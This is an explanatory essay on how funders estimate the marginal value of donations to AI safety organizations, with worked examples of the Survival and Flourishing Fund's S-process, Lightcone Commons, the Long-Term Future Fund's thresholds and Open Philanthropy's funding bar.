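# The marginal value of an extra dollar to AI safety organizations

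## What the next dollar buys, and who is asking

AI safety organizations are research groups, policy institutes and training programs that try to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Few of them have customers, so most depend on donations. A person or foundation considering a donation wants to know what it would achieve that would not happen anyway. They therefore need to estimate marginal value, the good that the next dollar does. Marginal value is easy to confuse with average value, which is all the good an organization has done divided by all the dollars it has received, but the two can differ greatly.

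Suppose a training program prepares researchers for work in AI safety, and suppose (unrealistically) that everyone agrees how many researchers each sum of money adds to the field:

| Money | Researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 40 | $25,000 |
| Second $1 million | 16 | $62,500 |
| Third $1 million | 4 | $250,000 |
| Fourth $1 million (not yet raised) | 2 | $500,000 |

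The program has raised $3 million and added 60 researchers, at an average of $50,000 each. It can honestly cite that average when fundraising, but a donor who gives now would be funding its fourth million, where each additional researcher costs $500,000. A younger program has spent $200,000 and added two researchers, at $100,000 each. It turned away good applicants because it lacked money, and another $200,000 would let it add four more researchers. A donor who compares averages would pick the older program, although the younger one would add ten times as many researchers per dollar.

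The fall from 40 researchers to 2 illustrates diminishing returns, the drop in marginal value as an organization or a whole field receives more money. A sensible manager picks the best applicants and the most useful projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. Room for more funding is the amount an organization could still receive before an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere, so it depends on the other uses of the money as well as on how much the organization could spend.

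*Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a fundraising letter that shows donors roughly what the next dollar buys at each stage. The letter is from Balsa Research, a small think tank that Mowshowitz advises and that works on American shipping law, not AI. With $250,000, Balsa could carry on much as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000, it could grow as fast as it thinks is realistic in twelve months. Most of the extra $400,000 would pay for a national security analyst and an economic analyst, at about $150,000 each, and a part-time legislative drafter, at about $80,000. But $650,000 is Balsa's own estimate of what it can use. If an analyst somewhere else would do more good than Balsa's second analyst, Balsa's room for more funding ends well before that figure.

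### The rule for dividing a budget

A foundation with a fixed budget faces the donor's choice many times over. If the last dollar to one recipient does less good than the last dollar to another, then moving a dollar across raises the total, and the foundation can keep moving dollars until the two are equal. In symbols, let V_i(x_i) be the good that recipient i does with a grant of x_i, and let the grants add up to the budget. When every curve flattens as it rises, the total is greatest where

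V_i′(x_i) = λ for every recipient that gets money, and V_i′(0) ≤ λ for every applicant that gets none.

V_i′ is marginal value, the slope of the curve. The common value λ is the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Every method of estimating marginal value in this field, however rough, is meant to bring funding closer to this division.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that an additional dollar should do roughly the same good in any of its funds, because otherwise the organization should shift money to the fund with the higher return. The same reasoning works between institutions. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving applied it to GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, arguing that if the two had different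 bars, they could do more good with the same money by moving some to the one with the higher bar.

The rule depends on diminishing returns, which a brand-new project often does not have. A pilot may never start if it receives only $10,000 of the $25,000 it needs, so a funder has to value the whole grant at once. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement of August 2026, a first grant of about that size often decides whether a pilot runs. According to Berger's letter, many of Coefficient's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar, but staff had to recruit a founder, or in effect create the organization, before there was anything to fund. A funder who compares only the last dollars given to existing applicants will miss such grants.

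### What would have happened anyway

The marginal value of a donation depends on what would have happened without it, including what other donors would have given. Suppose someone gives $100,000 to a group whose budget Coefficient would otherwise have filled. The group does what it would have done anyway, and Coefficient has $100,000 left for its next-best grant. In effect, the donor has funded a grant near Coefficient's funding bar, chosen by Coefficient's staff, which may be a good use of the money but isn't what the donor intended.

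Donors therefore wait for each other to give first. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share the cost of grants, points out that investors want to be early because early money gets more equity, while charitable donors want to be last. If others pay first, a donor who waits keeps more money for causes that nobody else supports. To counter this, the platform splits the cost of a shared project in proportion to what each funder gives in that round.

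Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who makes grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has tried another remedy. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a matching scheme in which he pays part of some grants only as outside donations arrive, at a rate such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars per outside dollar. One research group, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), got a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which $994,000 was a matching pledge. At a rate of 1, a small donor's dollar brings in a second dollar from Tallinn. The credit the donor should take for that second dollar depends on what Tallinn would have done with it if the match had gone unclaimed.

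A group may lack a large funder's money because the funder hasn't looked at it, rather than because it fell below the funder's bar. Berger's letter describes expanding old grantees and creating new ones as competing for "scarce grantmaker time", so some good applicants presumably have to wait. A donor who knows such a group well may have an advantage over the foundation, at least until the foundation reviews it.

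### Why the numbers are hard to get

Global health offers a contrast. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports a $62.6 million grant for campaigns in four Nigerian states that will hand out more than 16 million mosquito nets and protect over 27 million people. That is about $4 a net, and trials give a fair idea of how many deaths nets prevent.

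An AI safety grant has no such chain of evidence behind it. It is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, but nobody can observe how likely the catastrophe was before or after the grant, so evaluators rely on more immediate signs of success. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students had started on the side, with five fellows in its first cohort. It became MATS, which now trains several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant looks excellent, but the 80% figure measures careers rather than any fall in risk, and it includes people who would have entered the field without MATS. It also describes the average alumnus, not the additional alumni that more funding would produce. The program's success was also hard to foresee. Berger writes that many of Coefficient's most important grantees did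 not look important at the start.

The grants are also few and have little in common. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA (which screens orders for synthetic DNA), $783,000 for a center for AI journalism, $336,000 for an AI safety hub in Singapore, and $258,000 for the work of a single theorist. There is no obvious unit for comparing all four. Learning from past results is slow because the payoffs are so uneven. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a rare great success to make up for the rest. If so, even a long list of past grants contains only a handful that show what a successful grant looks like before it succeeds.

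A harder problem is that some grants may do harm. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, quote their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by favoring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. If it would increase the risk, an extra dollar spent supporting that regulation has negative value. A donor who buys mosquito nets may save no one, but seldom has to worry about making malaria worse. Open Philanthropy responded by funding research, institutions and training, and by supporting people who disagreed with one another. It funded both the researchers who found that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and a group at RAND that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. Spreading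 money this way guards against relying entirely on one mistaken view, but it does not identify the harmful grants.

Applicants cannot settle these questions either. Lightcone Commons notes that they have every incentive to pitch hard, that very few signs reliably separate good grants from bad, and that even an organization's room for more funding is often very hard to establish.

Funders ask people who know the field for their judgment and turn it into numbers. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, evaluators draw a curve for each applicant showing how the value of a further dollar falls as the grant grows. Others name a price they would pay for a small cut in the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that would kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. All three methods look more exact than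 the opinions that go into them. In the 2025 S-process round, one panel of evaluators recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, another $1,002,000, and a third nothing. Conflicts of interest may explain some of that gap, and so may the fact that a dollar from one panel lowers the value of the next dollar from another, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, though other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. It directed more than $1 billion that year across all its causes. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in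 2026, about half of it to GiveWell's charities. In the spring, Coefficient's AI teams expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work this year. These figures are not quite consistent, because the money that doesn't go to GiveWell's charities also has to cover biosecurity, farm animals, housing and more, but AI work clearly gets hundreds of millions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund works on a much smaller scale. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million of Tallinn's money, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had planned. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* again estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the next round. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists suggested grants for other donors beyond the level that Tallinn paid for.

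Small grantmaking changed in August 2026, when the LTFF's managers announced that they would close the fund. The LTFF, which EA Funds had run since 2017, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in all, or a little over $40,000 each on average. According to TNW, a single Coefficient grant to the research group Redwood Research in November 2025 was worth $36.6 million, more than the LTFF gave in its whole life and more than Tallinn's entire 2025 round. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives as one reason for the closure that few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas several funders have since set up programs that make them in volume. An LTFF grant in the fund's early years therefore probably had fewer substitutes than the same grant would have today.

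About a quarter of the LTFF's last $3.7 million goes to its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will usually be under $150,000. Most of the rest goes through Lightcone Commons, which expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* adds that another fund open to the public, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, is closing too. Small donors therefore have to choose between new funds with short records and picking organizations themselves. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns against picking alone, because people who do so tend to find the most visible groups, which are often the ones that least need another dollar. The warning comes from a fund that is raising money, but it is consistent with the calculations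 for the two training programs.

### Plenty and shortage

The supply of money has swung widely, and funders' bar for making grants has moved with it. Money was plentiful in 2021, when Good Ventures was rich and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was preparing to give on a huge scale. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its promised grants stopped. Good Ventures' assets had also fallen, and Coefficient Giving has said that this was one reason its bar for global health grants rose in 2023 to roughly 2,100x, or 2,100 of its own units of benefit for each dollar. By the end of 2025 those assets had grown by about half, and in July 2026 Coefficient cut the global health bar from 2,000x to 1,000x. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI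 safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has now done so. Chen also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI, in which case a crash in AI shares would reduce funding from the field's existing donors as well as its new ones.

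## Drawing a value curve for each applicant and dividing the budget

The S-process follows the rule for dividing a budget almost exactly. After the evaluators draw their curves, software allocates the money a little at a time to wherever the next dollar looks most valuable. The S stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Because the curves cover grants of every size, the software can show how much each applicant would receive if Jaan Tallinn trusted one evaluator with more money and another with less.

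A round starts when Tallinn chooses the evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. There were six in 2021, and twelve in both 2024 and 2025. They read the applications, declare conflicts of interest, and draw a curve, which the fund calls a marginal value function, for each applicant. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalls that at first a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the bend of the curve between those two points. Recommenders also had to value "hold", an entry on the list that stood for keeping the money for a later round.

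The recommenders meet three or four times, for about three hours each. They vote on which disagreements to discuss, and they can redraw their curves until the last meeting ends. Tallinn and any other funders in the round also draw a curve for each recommender, showing how much they value the first dollar that recommender places and how quickly that value falls. These curves determine how much each recommender can allocate. In 2021 the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

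The software then cycles through the recommenders. On each turn, it allocates $1,000 to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most, given what the applicant has already received from anyone. It repeats this until the budgets run out. The fund's account describes the turn-taking, while the $1,000 step comes from Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times. Funders can adjust the amounts at the end, and can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

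### A worked example

Suppose there is one recommender with $300,000 and two applicants, and both curves are straight lines. A's first dollar is worth 10 and its last useful dollar is its 400,000th. B's first dollar is worth 6 and its last useful dollar is its 300,000th. After a grant of x dollars, the next dollar is worth

10 − x/40,000 to A, and 6 − x/50,000 to B.

The first 160 turns all go to A, because its next dollar is worth more than 6 until it has $160,000. After that, the next dollar is worth about the same to each, and the software switches between them. B gets about five turns for every four of A's, because the value of A's next dollar falls faster. When the money runs out, A has about $222,000 and B about $78,000, and the last dollar to each is worth 4.4.

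Now suppose the recommender gives "hold" a constant value of 5, which serves as a funding bar set by hand. No applicant should get a dollar worth less than that, so A gets $200,000, B gets $50,000, and the remaining $50,000 goes back to the funder.

The final example again leaves out "hold", and A now claims that it could use $600,000. A's first dollar is still worth 10, but its line falls more gently.

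| Case | A | B | Held | Value of last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $222,000 | $78,000 | no option | 4.4 |
| "Hold" worth 5 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 5.0 |
| A claims it could use $600,000 | $273,000 | $27,000 | no option | 5.5 |

A gains about $51,000 from B by naming a bigger number. The last dollar also appears to do more good than before, although nothing about A's work has changed. If the recommender had kept "hold" at 5, A's claim would also have absorbed the $50,000 in reserve.

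### Why it paid to ask for more

Mowshowitz criticized the software's default value curve after the 2021 round, which gave out $9.6 million. The default was a straight line, so a recommender who accepted that a group could spend $1 million also accepted that its 500,000th dollar did half as much good as its first. A group that asked for $100,000 and had no plans beyond that would find it hard to get even that much.

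Real curves often have a kink. Suppose A needs $200,000 to employ two researchers and has no good use for more. If a recommender honestly enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar, the line falls to zero there, and A in the example would receive only $143,000, which isn't enough to employ both researchers. To get A the full $200,000, the recommender would have to pretend that A could use about $333,000. Bending the curve outward helps, but Mowshowitz found that the grant was still somewhat low unless the bend was extreme, and he thought an extreme bend was rather dishonest.

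He therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and have a credible story about how they would spend it. He also disliked that groups that win large grants feel pressure to spend the money, because saving it will make it harder to raise more. Some recommenders tried telling grantees that they didn't need to hurry, without knowing whether it would help.

By 2024 the fund had begun letting recommenders build a curve from several straight pieces, so they could value A's first $200,000 at 10 per dollar and everything after that at nothing. A would then get $200,000 and B the other $100,000. The incentive to ask for more is weaker but probably not gone. Mowshowitz saw many 2024 applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent, as his own published advice had encouraged. He went through the list a second time to mark down aggressive requests and favor modest ones. He guesses that asking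 for more still pays on average, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

### Too much money, then too little

Mowshowitz thought the 2021 round had too much money for the applicants it attracted. Any one recommender in charge of the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found some projects that the others did not.

In those conditions an applicant's rank matters much less than whether its first dollar is worth more than the "hold" value. In the worked example, with "hold" at 5, A and B together receive $250,000 whether the budget is $300,000 or $600,000, and the rest goes back. A third applicant would get something if its first dollar were worth 5.1, but nothing if it were worth 4.9, however large the budget. Mowshowitz described the 2021 test as mostly pass or fail, with recommenders looking for reasons to reject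 applicants. Most of an extra dollar donated to that round would have gone into the reserve.

Three years later he found more than twice as many applications, of higher quality, and could not fund everything even in his top group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that he would gladly have seen his choices in the fund's 2026 round get vastly more money than the round had available. If he is right, another dollar in that round would have gone to a project that at least one recommender strongly wanted to fund.

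Judging how good such a project is in absolute terms is harder, because the numbers on the curves have no fixed unit. Mowshowitz believes that honest estimates would differ between applicants by factors of ten or a hundred, but in 2021 nobody entered differences that large. Recommenders more or less ranked the applicants on a narrow scale, which spreads grants more widely. If A's first dollar were really worth 1,000 rather than 10, A should receive the entire $300,000 in the example and B nothing. Spreading the grants may be wise when nobody trusts the estimates, but a "last dollar worth 4.4" can then be compared only with other values on the same recommender's list.

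The recommenders also have little time. For the 2026 round, the fund asked each of them for about 30 hours, and there were over 200 applications even after it had screened out those without an initial endorsement. That is about nine minutes per application if meetings take no time. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and says the process was still breaking down under the load. In 2024, his most thorough checks usually consisted of a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes and a little reading. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, and he concedes that this favors insiders.

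### One enthusiast or several mild supporters

Turn-taking favors projects that one recommender loves. Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. Each has a favorite project that they value at 9 per dollar, up to $100,000, and that the other two value at 0. All three value a fourth project at 5 per dollar. When they take turns, each recommender funds their favorite, and the fourth project gets nothing. A single person allocating $300,000 according to the three recommenders' average scores would fund the fourth project first, because its average is 5 and each favorite's is 3.

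The fund intends this, and warns in its announcements that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. One advantage is that the software never has to compare one person's numbers with another's. A recommender who multiplies every score by ten gains no influence, because the order of the list stays the same. The method also suits a funder who picks people for their differences. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, says Tallinn habitually recruits people with quite different views of the world and gives them wide latitude. Averaging their scores would eliminate many of the unusual grants that come from those differences.

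An applicant can therefore lose significant funding when an evaluator who is enthusiastic about it doesn't take part. In 2021 Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, which he would have supported, and he believes his absence cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean recommender" added that year, a simulated extra participant whose curves are the average of everyone's. The round's human recommenders were split into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. The fund expected to distribute $19.86 million, of which $19.01 million followed the round's recommendations and the rest had gone out earlier as advance grants. The Main Track accounted for $11.78 million of the recommended funding, the Freedom Track for $3.29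 million, the Fairness Track for $2.26 million and the synthetic mean for $1.69 million.

The two rounds with a synthetic mean produced some striking contrasts (in thousands of dollars):

| Applicant and round | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 639 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Future Society, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
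| Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025 | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR AI, 2025 | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

A few enthusiasts seem to have outweighed a doubtful majority on MATS. The Future Society, a policy group, seems to be the opposite case, a project that several people liked but nobody put first. The gap also reflects things other than disagreement. The tracks had different aims and budgets, and the average included people who were told to give extra weight to freedom or fairness. The synthetic mean had only about 9% of the money, so its budget ran out while many decent options remained on its list.

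A zero can also mean that someone else has already funded the organization. If the synthetic mean is given turns like the recommenders, as Mowshowitz's account implies, then every $1,000 that the Main Track gave MATS lowered the value of the next $1,000 on the averaged curve. Some recommenders also adjusted their own scores for funding they expected from others. Mowshowitz, who was in the Freedom Track, strongly marked down every program that trains or recruits people for the field, partly because he expected others to rate such programs highly and the Main Track to fund them generously.

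In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund changed the averaging by weighting the curves to give each recommender equal influence, presumably because a plain average gives more influence to recommenders who write bigger numbers. The synthetic mean's share stayed at about a tenth, or $3.58 million. Over two-fifths of that went to three organizations, FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. By then the tracks had lost much of their meaning, because recommenders moved freely between them. The three Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million.

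Matching pledges, introduced in 2025, make that year's round even harder to compare with 2024's. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants that agreed to take some of their money as a match, counting the outside donations needed to claim the pledge as part of the grant's effect. Pledges came to about $9.7 million, more than a quarter of the round's recommendations, including $1.39 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The boost makes sense if the match draws in new money, but it overstates the effect of Tallinn's money if the outside donors would have given anyway.

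### Harmful grants and shared favorites

Letting one enthusiast decide is open to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can act alone, whoever most overestimates the action's value will go ahead. In 2021 recommenders could not enter negative values on their curves. A recommender who thought a project useless and one who thought it dangerous would both leave it at zero, and neither could stop a third from funding it. Several projects lost support after others argued that they would do harm, but that depended on persuading the projects' supporters. Mowshowitz proposed letting people enter negative numbers that everyone could see.

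The fund has instead let recommenders publicly disown a grant, and it marks disowned grants with an asterisk. It marked none in 2023. In 2024 two recommenders disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, and in 2025 two disowned a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. The asterisk is useful to other donors because it shows that someone objected, but Tallinn still makes the grant at the same size.

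Recommenders also have a reason to hold back on projects that everybody likes. If two of them value an applicant highly, either can lower their curve a little, leave the other to pay, and spend the savings on something that nobody else would fund. Donors play the same waiting game on a larger scale. Mowshowitz says the temptation was strong once people could see the likely results, but that his colleagues in 2021 resisted it. He suggested first funding whatever most recommenders would support if they were deciding alone, so that nobody gave up a favorite project by paying for one that others also liked.

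### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a version of the S-process that any funder giving away at least $100,000 a year can join. He describes it using ordered funding lists instead of curves. An evaluator names the best project and funds it until the next dollar there is only as good as the first dollar to a second project, then funds both until the first dollar to a third is as good, and so on. Funders can make the same kind of list for evaluators, or list projects directly.

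A list keeps everything in a recommender's curves that the turn-taking uses. The recommender in the worked example would write "$160,000 to A, then $5 to B for every $4 to A." With a budget of $300,000, this again gives A about $222,000 and B about $78,000, and the same list gives the right split for any other budget without further questions. The list leaves out the values themselves, the 10 and the 6. Nobody could compare those between people anyway, but without them there is no simple way to build an average recommender. The funder must also decide how far down the list projects are still worth funding. Mowshowitz describes the platform as using curves and turns, as before, but both methods divide the money the same way.

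The platform splits shared costs in proportion to funders' budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Two funders who both list a project therefore share its cost, but a funder who likes the project and leaves it off their list still pays nothing. To limit this, the platform lets every funder and evaluator see everyone's list by default, and Mowshowitz argues that anyone gaming the system would be visible to the others. Lightcone Commons calls the algorithm imperfect but "good enough".

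Habryka also dropped several of the fund's rules. Evaluators no longer have to attend meetings or look at every application, applicants no longer need an advance grant to get full consideration, and matching pledges get no automatic boost. This should ease the strain that Mowshowitz saw in the 2026 round, since evaluators can keep to subjects they know. Nobody can veto a grant, so the unilateralist's curse remains. Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, and 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. An evaluator who advises a funder to keep the money therefore earns nothing on it, which could lead evaluators to recommend "hold" too rarely.

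For the first round, Habryka's tentative list of funding had $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the LTFF, which was winding down. The platform had decided the round's grants by mid-November. Tallinn's money was conditional on other funders putting in $10 million, and the others on the list had already offered about $14 million. If they kept to that, one more dollar from an outside donor would have released none of Tallinn's money, even though his condition looks like a match. The dollar's marginal value would have been the value of the next project on the donor's own list.

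## Ranking grants and setting a funding bar

A funder can find its bar without drawing a curve for every applicant. It can score the applications and fund them from the highest score down until the money runs out. The bar is the score of the last grant funded, so a larger budget lowers it. The LTFF set its bar for small grants roughly this way. Open Philanthropy used a looser version after FTX collapsed to work out which of its past grants it would still make.

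### Reading the threshold off a list

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained to donors in August 2023 how the Long-Term Future Fund chose grants. One manager studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above the current threshold. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263.

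To show what more money would buy, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top. A made-up list of four shows how this works:

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.3 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| C | 2.8 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| D | 2.4 | $30,000 | $180,000 |

With $100,000, the fund can afford A and B, and another $50,000 pays for C.

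The real list gave these thresholds:

| Money for six months | Threshold | When the fund used it |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | never |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | never |
| $5 million | 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | before November 2022 |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | never |

In August 2023 the threshold was 2.9, between the $1 million and $5 million tiers. Zhang blended real applications into fictional ones to illustrate each tier. With only $100,000, the fund might give $55,000 to a computer science graduate with a PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about AI into Spanish. With $10 million, it might also spend $2,000 to send a student to a conference to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly impactful.

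Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a top university who wants a stipend for independent research. The applicant shows some interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional, and a mentor is more excited about the proposal than the managers are. The median application of this kind scored a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so many of these applicants fell below the threshold when it rose in November 2022.

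Two later lists described applications close to the bar. In November 2023 the managers gave ten examples of those they had turned down for lack of money, which asked for between $7,000 and $130,000. A year later the Long-Term Future Fund listed nine that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Most of the money would have paid for individuals' time. The smallest amount on the 2024 list was $6,000, for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest was $175,000, for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. Several of the 2024 applicants had published in good venues, unlike the typical borderline applicant Zhang described the year before. The bar may have risen, or the fund may have picked flattering examples. One reader complained that the 2024 list didn't show which applications had passed,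 but that probably matters little to a donor, because the fund expected extra money to support projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

### How much worse is the next grant?

The managers scored carefully only near the threshold, because they mainly wanted to know whether a grant would pass. That does little harm while the budget stays about the same, but the tiers at $100,000 and $10 million depend on scores far from the threshold.

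A ranking also doesn't show how much better one grant is than another. In the made-up list, C might do almost as much good per dollar as B, or only a tenth as much. A donor choosing between the LTFF and another organization needs to know which, and can't tell from scores of 3.3 and 2.8.

The managers guessed at the fund's room for more funding in their appeal for money, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023; calebp is Parikh's username). The fund's target was about $6 million over six months. Oliver Habryka, then one of its managers, thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best grants he had seen, but was unsure about the value of more than about $2 million. The two estimates may therefore have differed by a factor of three.

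Parikh guessed that $100 at the end of August was as useful as $140 three months later, because applications were unusually good and cash was short. A commenter, Tyler Maule, thought such a steep drop in value was implausible. Many of the grants were stipends lasting six to twelve months, so the fund could have paid half immediately and the rest after the December donations arrived. Two weeks after the appeal, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Zhang then judged that the fund was no longer very short of money, though it could still make good use of more.

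Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, argues against using the LTFF as a benchmark for other grants. He wrote the piece some years earlier for SoGive, which evaluates charities. His main objections are:

- The fund's returns diminished fairly steeply, so the value of its marginal grant kept moving.
- Its bets might pay off in one year and fail in another, and its value per dollar could differ a hundredfold between years.
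- Its managers spent about an hour on each grant, and an evaluator with more time should find better ones.
- Much of its money went to technical AI safety, and one might as well estimate the value of that work directly, as he does when he sets his own price thresholds.

He adds that unpublished research left him unimpressed by the fund's track record, but readers can't check that.

A moving benchmark is awkward for an evaluator who wants one figure to last several years, but it matters less to someone donating this month, who needs to know only about this month's marginal grant. The shortage of time is more serious, though most of the fund's managers worked on the same problems in their day jobs and so already knew the subject when they read an application. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, from December 2024, argues instead that other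 funders often demanded a long track record or avoided controversial work. A fund that fills such gaps can still have a mediocre marginal grant, and the document concedes that its argument is no substitute for a cost-effectiveness analysis.

### Open Philanthropy sorts its past grants

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new "longtermist" funding commitments, a category that covered AI risk, pandemics and building the community of people who work on them. FTX's collapse and Good Ventures' losses had left less money for a growing number of good projects. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, which Open Philanthropy published in early 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained how he had set a new funding bar.

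Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists, adding some grants by FTX's funders. They ranked one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. Taken literally, that test favors large grants. A $5 million grant that does 8 units of good per dollar would rank above a $50,000 grant that does 10, although a fixed budget does more good if the small grant is funded first. Karnofsky later agreed that value per dollar was the better test, and suspected that most people had used it anyway. They also ranked parts of some grants separately, so a project's first million dollars could rank well above its second.

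He then looked at how much the organization could spend. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. He set the bar so that spending could roughly double before reaching the rate that would exhaust the capital in 20 years.

Finally, Karnofsky divided the ranked list into tiers. Staff would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and would fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Of the longtermist grant dollars from the previous 18 months, about 40% fell in tier 4 or better and about 70% in tier 5 or better. He thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would clear the new bar.

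He did not regard the other 45% as bad grants. One grant that would have failed the new test helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, regrets that grant mainly because it damaged other people's reputations. He argues that if expected funding halves and none of a funder's past grants look worse, the funder was spending too cautiously before.

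Karnofsky wanted to estimate the value per dollar of every grant and compare it with the weakest grant he expected to make. He had seen several attempts at this but trusted none of them enough to overrule informal judgment. The bar therefore kept spending at a sustainable pace without establishing how much good a tier-4 grant did. He also couldn't describe the bar publicly in any detail, because staff defined it by comparison with particular past grants. One commenter, who helped start new charities, wrote that this made his team more hesitant to launch longtermist groups than global health ones, where funders publish their bars. Another suggested treating each placement as accurate only to within one tier. An error of that size could easily decide whether a project got funded.

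### Keeping the bar and doubling the spending

In March 2024 Berger announced that Open Philanthropy would keep the higher bar but try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. A funder normally has to lower its bar to spend more, but Berger hoped to avoid this because he estimated that the pool of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. At that rate the pool would double in under two years, though he saw early signs that growth was slowing. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or spend the money on something else.

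Where data are lacking, Berger assumes logarithmic returns, which means that marginal value is inversely proportional to total spending, so halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next dollar. FTX's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, so under this assumption the next dollar became more than twice as valuable. The assumption is convenient, but it specifies how much value drops from one grant to the next, which no one has measured.

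A commenter called the plan "wildly conservative". He estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year and could spend over $20 billion in total, so doubling its annual spending would still use less than 2% of the money each year. Many people who had thought hard about the question expected AI to match human abilities within ten years, and some within five.

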